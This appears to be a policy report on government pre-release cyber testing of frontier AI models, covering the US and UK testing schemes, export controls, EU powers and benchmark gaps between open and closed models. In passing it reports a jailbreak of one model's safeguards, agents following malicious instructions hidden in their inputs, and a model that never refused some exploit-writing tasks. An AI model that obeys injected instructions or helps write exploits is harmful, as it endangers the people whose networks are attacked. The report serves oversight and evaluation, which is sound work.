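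UK AISI publishes many of its scores and names the models, so a developer takes a bigger public risk by accepting a British test than an American one. OpenAI and Anthropic have both accepted British tests repeatedly. This is good evidence that companies will cooperate without secrecy, though it is weakened because the public doesn't know whether developers can veto publication.

British access also depends on American law. When the Commerce Department restricted Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, it required a licence for any foreign person to use them, inside or outside the United States, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026). British testers would presumably have needed one, so Anthropic might have been unable to let UK AISI test the models even if it wanted to.

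### Who has taken part

The table covers what was public in early December 2026. "Unknown" means neither the company nor a government seems to have confirmed anything. The tests in the third column took place before general release.

| Developer | Agreement with NIST's centre | Known government tests before release | Examples of published cyber results, and who published them |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024, later renegotiated | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra (US); GPT-6.2 Astra (UK) | UK AISI; OpenAI |
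| Anthropic | 2024, later renegotiated | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mythos Preview (UK) | UK AISI; Anthropic |
| Google DeepMind | May 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon (US) | Booz Allen |
| Microsoft | May 2026 | Unknown | Unknown |
| xAI | May 2026 | Unknown | Booz Allen |
| Meta | None by late June 2026; unknown since | Unknown | Unknown |
| Amazon | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Mistral (France) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
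| Chinese developers, such as Moonshot and DeepSeek | None known | None known | UK AISI and CAISI jointly, for Moonshot's Kimi K3 after release |

The missing information about Amazon and Mistral doesn't mean that they refused. Officials may never have asked them, or the companies may have taken part without publicity. Mistral's open-weight models fall outside the August framework in any case.

The public has official cyber scores for models from OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese developers, but apparently not for models from Google, Microsoft or xAI, which all have agreements with the American centre. The agreements may help officials learn about a model, but they have done little to inform anyone else.

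### What a developer gains and risks

A developer can get free expert help from a government test. UK AISI has found vulnerabilities in OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and a company would rather learn of them from a tester than from an attack. Early testing also gives the developer time to respond to officials' concerns. A way around a model's safeguards, for example, is cheaper to fix before launch than after millions of customers have started using the model.

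Taking part should also improve a company's reputation, but the secrecy of the American process weakens this incentive. A developer can announce that it submitted a model, as Altman did, though it can't cite an official score. Secrecy also protects a developer from an embarrassing score, so the American scheme is less likely than the British one to either help or harm its reputation.

Companies that want government contracts have another reason to cooperate, although the June order doesn't make testing a condition of any contract. The law firm Ropes & Gray points to California, which recently set up a certification scheme for companies that sell AI to the state. The firm thinks such standards can quickly shape what other buyers expect. A federal agency could similarly buy only models that had been through an official cyber test. A company could still refuse the test, but it would lose the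 sale.

The most obvious drawback of taking part is delay. By UK AISI's February estimate, the length of cyber tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, or grows by about 16% a month. A developer that holds a model back for 30 days will therefore face somewhat stronger competition. The delay matters less if all rivals accept it, but developers of open-weight models don't have to accept it.

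A developer might accept a short delay to avoid a longer interruption later:

Take part if r × W > D

Here r is how much taking part reduces the chance that the government forces the model off the market, W is the cost of a forced withdrawal, and D is the cost of the delay. Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 for about 19 days in June, and the public waited 13 days for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 after its limited launch. If losing a model that customers already use costs five times as much per day as delaying a new one, then W is 95 and D is 13, measured in days of delay. Taking part is then worthwhile if it reduces the chance of a forced withdrawal by at least 14 percentage points.

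An agreement with CAISI probably did not reduce the risk much in early 2026, because Anthropic had one and still had to withdraw its models. Developers would benefit more from a review that ended in a clear written decision.

Developers also worry about their secrets. Anyone who stole a model's weights, the trained parameters that determine how it behaves, could run the model without paying and remove its safeguards. The worry is greatest if a classified test requires a copy of the model in a government facility. The order mentions protection against leaks by insiders and theft of intellectual property, but Ropes & Gray warned in June that companies still had to negotiate the details. The firm also expects foreign developers to have trouble at home if they hand models to an American intelligence agency. That could easily deter a French company such as Mistral.

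Finally, a developer that expects the NSA to designate its model as covered has a reason not to take part, because designation may bring a further review and pressure to limit the model's first customers. That model may be the one officials most need to see. The best remedy is to make designation useful to the company, for example by promising a quick decision.

### Choosing the trusted partners

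Trusted partners get time to find and repair flaws in their systems before attackers can use the same model. Before the order, in April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected companies through Project Glasswing so that they could improve their defences. Under the order, the government helps choose the partners.

Nobody outside the process knows the criteria, although The Indian Express expected the framework to define a trusted partner. Ropes & Gray warns that early access could give some companies a competitive advantage. If a software firm can use the best model to check its code a month before a rival can, it can advertise a safer product, and the rival's customers remain exposed for longer.

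GPT-5.6 shows how much control the government can have over who gets access to a model. On 26 June, OpenAI limited the model to a small group of partners at the government's request. Kundu's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* reports that the administration approved these partners case by case. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6*, Altman accepted the safety testing but wrote, "I just don’t like the idea of the government picking the customers".

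He has a point, because approving each customer goes beyond the order's promise to "collaborate" on the choice. But the government may know which power company or hospital network is under attack, and a developer left to itself has a commercial reason to favour its largest customers. Published criteria would help with both problems. They could require a partner to run important systems or maintain widely used software, to keep the model secure, and to have enough staff to repair the flaws the model finds. Attackers would learn almost nothing from the criteria.

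The last criterion would exclude many of the organisations that need help most. Few rural hospitals or community banks, for example, employ people who can repair software. They would probably benefit more if their software suppliers were the trusted partners.

### Is the scheme voluntary in name only?

Ropes & Gray described the order as "voluntary today, baseline tomorrow". The firm argues that when most companies join a voluntary scheme, joining can become a standard of care, the level of caution expected of a responsible company. If criminals used an untested model to shut down a hospital, the hospital's lawyers could argue that a careful developer would have submitted the model for testing, as its competitors did. A company that foresees such a lawsuit may feel obliged to take part.

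That could take years, and the secrecy makes it harder, because a court would find it hard to hold a developer to a framework that the developer's critics can't read. But existing law put stronger pressure on developers within days.

On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched the models off for everyone to ensure compliance, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It believed the government was worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, and said it had received only "verbal evidence of a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to general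 use, but Anthropic restored Mythos 5 only for vetted American organisations.

OpenAI's delay came two weeks after the order to Anthropic. CAISI ran additional tests on GPT-5.6, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. The administration allowed the public release on 9 July, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*. The government had made a request rather than an order, and there is no public evidence that it threatened OpenAI. But OpenAI had just seen a rival lose its best models overnight. Washenko (2026) wrote "So much for voluntary review" in *OpenAI will initially only release ChatGPT 5.6 to government-approved customers*.

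Both cases happened before the framework was ready, and its defenders can fairly say that it was supposed to replace this kind of improvisation. OpenAI similarly said it complied to help develop "a repeatable process for future model releases" and that such government access shouldn't become permanent. The framework may have made reviews more predictable since August, but the public can't check whether it has.

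Meta is the best evidence that a company can decline to sign. Seven weeks after Google, Microsoft and xAI signed their agreements, Meta still had none, although Hale's *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (2026) describes pressure to join. No penalty became public, and the White House still invited Meta to its August meeting.

The scheme seems voluntary in law but less so for a company that has released, or is about to release, a very capable model. Such a company can decline the test, but the Commerce Department can still use export controls. A promise not to use those controls while a developer cooperates with a review would make the choice freer, though the government would probably want an exception for emergencies.

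### Is it too weak?

Other critics think the government has too little power over developers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for mandatory safety reviews of both open-weight and proprietary models. On 10 June, two days before the Commerce Department's order, Anthropic called for the government to be able to block models with unacceptable risks. That position is consistent with its objection to the order, which used a different power. Anthropic objected partly because it thought officials hadn't followed fair procedures or based their decision on facts.

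A voluntary scheme can miss a dangerous model even when most developers take part. Suppose six developers are about to release models that can take over a company network, and each has a 90% chance of submitting its model. If they decide independently, officials have only about a 53% chance of seeing all six. Early warning of the next dangerous model therefore requires almost every developer to take part almost every time. In practice, developers influence one another, which could make full participation more likely or lead several to leave at once.

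Martijn Rasser, of the think tank Special Competitive Studies Project, wrote in a LinkedIn post quoted by TAG24 that the country lacks a "statutory, predictable process" for evaluating frontier models. He argued that a voluntary framework for closed models "concentrates the uncertainty" on a few companies. This suggests a law could benefit the developers it binds, because they would know what the government could ask for and when it had to answer.

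The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, rejected regulation in August, saying that a regulatory regime would strangle innovation and be "obsolete 48 hours after" it had gone through the process. Zero Energy's short life supports him to the extent that a law shouldn't specify the tasks or the pass mark. But Congress could require developers to submit their most capable models and leave the test to specialists who update it, so that the requirement wouldn't become obsolete when a benchmark did.

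A better argument for voluntary testing is that testers need the developer's help. The developer has to supply a version without safeguards, explain which scaffold works best and fix faults during the test. A company compelled to take part might provide only what the law required, and its model could then get a falsely low score.

### What compulsion looks like

The EU has more legal power over developers than the US or the UK. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Its AI Office can evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, or to check compliance when the developer's documents are insufficient. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, through the developer's interface or by other technical means. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover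 or €15 million, whichever is higher.

This power reaches developers that the American framework leaves out. It applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, including Mistral and Chinese companies. The Act relaxes some duties for open-source models, but not for those that pose a systemic risk.

This power still doesn't let the AI Office routinely test every model before release. The Office needs one of the two grounds to evaluate a model, and developers can launch models without its approval. A right of access also doesn't give officials a good cyber benchmark or the people to run it. The voluntary British approach has so far produced more public evidence of what the newest models can do.

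But UK AISI depends on the goodwill of a few companies and could lose access if one of them changed its mind. The EU's power would then be much more valuable. A government could rely on cooperation for most tests and keep a legal right of access for developers that refuse.

Illinois will require audits from 2028. An audit usually checks whether a company follows its stated safety procedures, so a company could pass without anyone measuring how well its model attacks a network. The companies that signed the White House accord have promised to hire auditors at least a year earlier. Compared with that promise, a law mainly prevents a company from dropping the auditor when the findings are inconvenient. A legislature that wanted comparable cyber scores would also have to require a common test.

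## Testing openly released models without the developer's agreement

Government officials can download an open-weight model and test it without asking anyone. They can also test a closed model once it is on sale by opening an account like any other customer, but they get the public version with its safeguards on. They need the developer's agreement only while the developer controls every copy of a model and hasn't put it on sale.

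A government needs the developer's help most when testing closed models, because with an ordinary account it would get the same refusals that Booz Allen did. The developer could also see the tasks.

The main disadvantage of testing an open-weight model without the developer's agreement is usually delay, because officials can't start until attackers can download the model too. They also have to set it up themselves. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the Chinese company's model weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers. It chose a version that stores the model's numbers less precisely, because Z.ai seems to serve that version to its own customers. It then reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to rule out mistakes in the setup.

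GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower on mathematics benchmarks without a prompt that Z.ai had published. If a developer did not publish such a prompt, testers would underestimate its model and probably never find out.

Open weights also let the government run a model on its own computers, so the developer never sees the tasks. The developer can't change or withdraw the government's copy, so testers could run the same model on each new benchmark to check whether the new tasks are harder than the previous ones.

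### The evaluation of DeepSeek

CAISI published the first evaluation in its series on Chinese models on 30 September 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights locally rather than using the company's own service, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

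The cyber benchmarks included CVE-Bench, which tests attacks on web applications, and the Cybench puzzles. CAISI gave these scores in December 2025, when it added Kimi K2 Thinking, a new model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI:

| Model | Country | Weights | CVE-Bench | Cybench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | US | closed | 65.6% | 73.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | US | closed | 66.7% | 46.9% |
| gpt-oss | US | open | 42.2% | 49.5% |
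| Kimi K2 Thinking | China | open | 50.5% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | China | open | 36.7% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | China | open | 36.0% | 35.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | China | open | 26.7% | 16.7% |

CAISI announced that the best American model solved over 20% more software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. On these two cyber benchmarks, the American model solved about 80% more.

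The gap between the American and Chinese models has less to do with nationality than the announcement suggests. The American open-weight model, gpt-oss, beat DeepSeek V3.1 by only 5.5 points on CVE-Bench and by 9.5 points on Cybench, or about four of Cybench's 40 puzzles. GPT-5 was far ahead of both models. Kimi K2 Thinking later overtook gpt-oss on only one of the two benchmarks.

CAISI also tested how easily attackers could make the models act against their users. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than agents built on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions hidden in the material they were working on. This result matters a lot to a company that wants to use DeepSeek, but it doesn't measure how well DeepSeek can carry out cyberattacks.

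### Putting different tests on one scale

In its May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI used a harder set of puzzles, CTF-Archive-Diamond, drawn from a training platform at Arizona State University. V4 Pro scored 32%, Claude Opus 4.6 46% and GPT-5.5 71%. V4 Pro's score is an estimate, because CAISI gave it only some of the puzzles.

It did this with item response theory, a method that exam boards use to compare students who answered different questions. The method gives each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ:

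Chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best fit the record of which models solved which tasks. It then converts the abilities to a scale on which every 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. Across five fields, including cyber, V4 Pro scored 800 points and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

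The method assumes that the tasks have the same order of difficulty for every model, and CAISI's next report, on GLM-5.2, shows that they don't. These are its cyber scores, with standard errors (doubling them gives roughly a 95% interval):

| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2 ± 1.1 | 65.6 ± 2.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7 ± 1.1 | 70.5 ± 2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1 ± 1.1 | 48.4 ± 3.0 |
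| GLM-5.2 | 21.4 ± 0.9 | 39.3 ± 2.9 |

As in the earlier tests, Mythos Preview was much better than GPT-5.5 at browser exploits but no better at puzzles, and a single number for cyber ability can't show both. The ExploitBench column shows the share of all checkpoints reached, while OpenAI gives full marks for any complete exploit, so these scores aren't comparable with the ones OpenAI published for Astra.

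GLM-5.2 refused most questions with an openly malicious purpose, but it never refused to continue on ten ExploitBench tasks. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* describes open models as far behind on safety. This seems right for exploit writing, but CAISI's overall verdict on GLM-5.2's safeguards and security was "mixed". Good refusals wouldn't help much, since people who run the model themselves can remove them.

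### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment on 23 July, so they presumably tested a hosted copy. NIST says the "specifics" of the hosting limited them to a selective set of cyber tests. They may have been unwilling to send private tasks to computers they didn't control, though they don't give that reason.

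The two main tests were ExploitBench and The Last Ones, with AISI's usual token limit.

| Result | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Most capable models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | – |
| Flaws fully exploited | 0 of 41 | – | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Attempts that completed The Last Ones | 1 of 10 | – | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |

Kimi K3 earned 32% on ExploitBench without developing a single complete exploit, which shows how much of that score can come from partial credit.

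The assessment shows 95% intervals only on its charts. The Wilson formula gives an interval of 0% to 9% for no successes in 41 tasks and would give 34% to 64% for 20 successes, so the testers had good evidence that Kimi K3 was worse at complete exploits. On the network, one success in ten gives 2% to 40%, which overlaps the 11% to 60% for Mythos Preview's three successes in April. The models differ more clearly in their average number of steps. Kimi K3 averaged 17, much closer to the 16 of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, than to Mythos Preview's 22.

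GLM-5.2's score of 24% is also slightly higher than the 21.4% CAISI reported two weeks earlier. If both tests had the same standard error, chance alone would produce a difference this large only about one time in 25, so the testers may have changed a setting. Kimi K3's lead over GLM-5.2 is probably more reliable than either model's exact score, if both models were tested under the same conditions.

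The testers say their results are preliminary and come from a small set of benchmarks. They estimated Kimi K3's overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone, so the margin of error is wider than for the other models. They also repeat AISI's usual warning that The Last Ones has no defenders and contains a planted route. They conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company networks by itself if someone tells it to and gives it a way in.

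The American models had their system-level safeguards switched off, while Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks. This compares ability fairly, but it understates how useful Kimi K3 is to a criminal, who can't get the American models with their safeguards off.

### How far behind the open models are

Defenders who can use the best closed models have a head start until open-weight models catch up. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, estimates this head start at 4 to 7 months.

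AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, looked for an earlier closed model with about the same results, and counted the months between the two release dates. It gave the models five attempts at each of its 70 narrow tasks, only eight of which are expert-level, and ten attempts at The Last Ones. CAISI and the research group Epoch AI have made similar estimates:

| Source | Open-weight model | Test | Gap |
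|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Narrow tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | just under 7 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Narrow tasks | 5 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | The Last Ones | more than 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | All its cyber tests | about 4 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields, including cyber | about 8 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Cyber index | 6–7 months |

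The last estimate is from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Epoch AI finds that the gap in general ability has averaged only four months since January 2026.

AISI's headline range leaves out its worst result for an open model. On The Last Ones, DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and wasn't among the best models for cyber even when it was released. V4 Pro was therefore more than seven months behind the frontier on that test.

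AISI gives the network results less weight because it has few ranges and can't tell whether a model got stuck because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't keep a long plan going. But an attacker needs both abilities, so a company worried about attacks on its whole network should probably give more weight to the longer gap.

In AISI's internal tests, the gap had been 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The current gap may be slightly shorter than the published figure, because AISI made no special effort to maximise the open models' performance.

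A shorter gap in months doesn't necessarily mean that the models are closer in skill. If the length of task that the best models can complete keeps doubling at a steady rate, then:

Ratio of task lengths = 2^(gap in months / doubling time in months)

AISI estimated in February that the length of tasks AI models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, if open models are six months behind the best closed models, the closed models can handle tasks about 2.4 times as long. If the length doubled every three months instead, a four-month gap would give a ratio of 2.5. Defenders would then have two months less to prepare, even though the ratio had not shrunk.

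Open models are more useful to attackers than the gap suggests because they are cheaper to run. At advertised prices, a 100-million-token attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Albert Ziegler of the security company XBOW, who says people can afford to give cheap models more time and that these models can then "leapfrog" the frontier.

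He is right if V4 Pro, the cheaper model, has some chance of success on each attempt. An attacker could make 71 attempts with V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.6, and if each had a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be about 51%. More attempts won't help if V4 Pro always gets stuck at the same step.

### The forecast for 2027

In December 2026, after the two Astra models had solved Zero Energy, Peter Haigh of the NCSC predicted that open models would probably have comparable cyber abilities during 2027. According to Help Net Security, he based this on a gap of 4 to 6 months, which he attributed to AISI. This is slightly shorter than the range AISI published in July.

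Haigh's forecast of "during 2027" allows for a much longer delay than the 4 to 6 months in his calculation. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, so that gap would put an equally capable open model between January and March 2027. Even CAISI's longer gap of eight months would put it in May.

AISI warned in July that it couldn't predict from its estimate whether open models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. Kimi K3's results that month gave some reason to doubt it. Kimi K3 developed no complete exploits for the 41 ExploitBench flaws, while Mythos Preview had developed 18 by May. The forecast also assumes that at least one developer will keep publishing the weights of very capable models, but developers could decide to sell access instead.

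AISI could check the forecast by running each leading open-weight model on Zero Energy. If one succeeded, the danger would be greater than when Astra succeeded, because nobody could monitor or recall every copy of the model.

### Ranking foreign rivals

CAISI compares American companies with their foreign competitors on behalf of a government that wants the American companies to win. NIST says the centre's duties include ensuring "U.S. dominance" of international standards. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick introduced the DeepSeek evaluation as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed that "American AI dominates". The "adversary" label also appeared in the South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025). A foreign buyer could reasonably suspect CAISI of choosing tests that favour American models.

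The cyber results show little sign of this. CAISI and UK AISI both found GLM-5.2 about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6, though AISI is a close partner of CAISI, so its result is not a fully independent check. Epoch AI, which is outside government, found a longer gap for GLM-5.3. CAISI has also published findings that help Chinese companies. It found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, and that none of the publicly known hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2.

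Developers aren't neutral either. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro about two months behind the best American models, while CAISI's put it about eight months behind. CAISI chose all its benchmarks before seeing the results, so it couldn't drop any that V4 Pro did well on. It could still have chosen benchmarks it expected to suit American models.

The best reply to the criticism is to publish the methods and tasks so that anyone can repeat the test. ExploitBench and CTF-Archive are public, and a university in any country could download GLM-5.2 and check its scores. But it couldn't repeat the tests of the American models, because the public can't get Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5 with system-level safeguards switched off. CAISI also keeps some tests private to avoid contamination, so outsiders can't check those results themselves. One of these is PortBench, the programming test on which V4 Pro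 trailed well behind GPT-5.5.

CAISI could make its comparisons easier to check by always including an American open-weight model, as it did with gpt-oss in 2025. Outsiders could then repeat the public tests on models from both countries, and readers could see how much of the gap comes from comparing open models with closed ones. But publishing the tasks wouldn't fix the political language. Lutnick's summary was misleading even if the scores are accurate.

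### Chinese models and the American framework

The Straits Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that the American framework exempts Chinese open-weight models. Outsiders can't confirm this while the framework stays secret. CAISI could still test these models after their release, even if they are exempt.

Without the developer's agreement, officials lose the framework's early access of up to 30 days. Testers had 11 days between Kimi K3's release and the planned publication of its weights, and they used seven of them to produce a preliminary assessment. If a developer publishes the weights on the day of release, testers have no time to assess the model beforehand.

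If a Chinese developer kept its best model closed, officials could test it only through the public service. They therefore probably couldn't use a classified benchmark, and the model might score low only because it refused to do the tasks.
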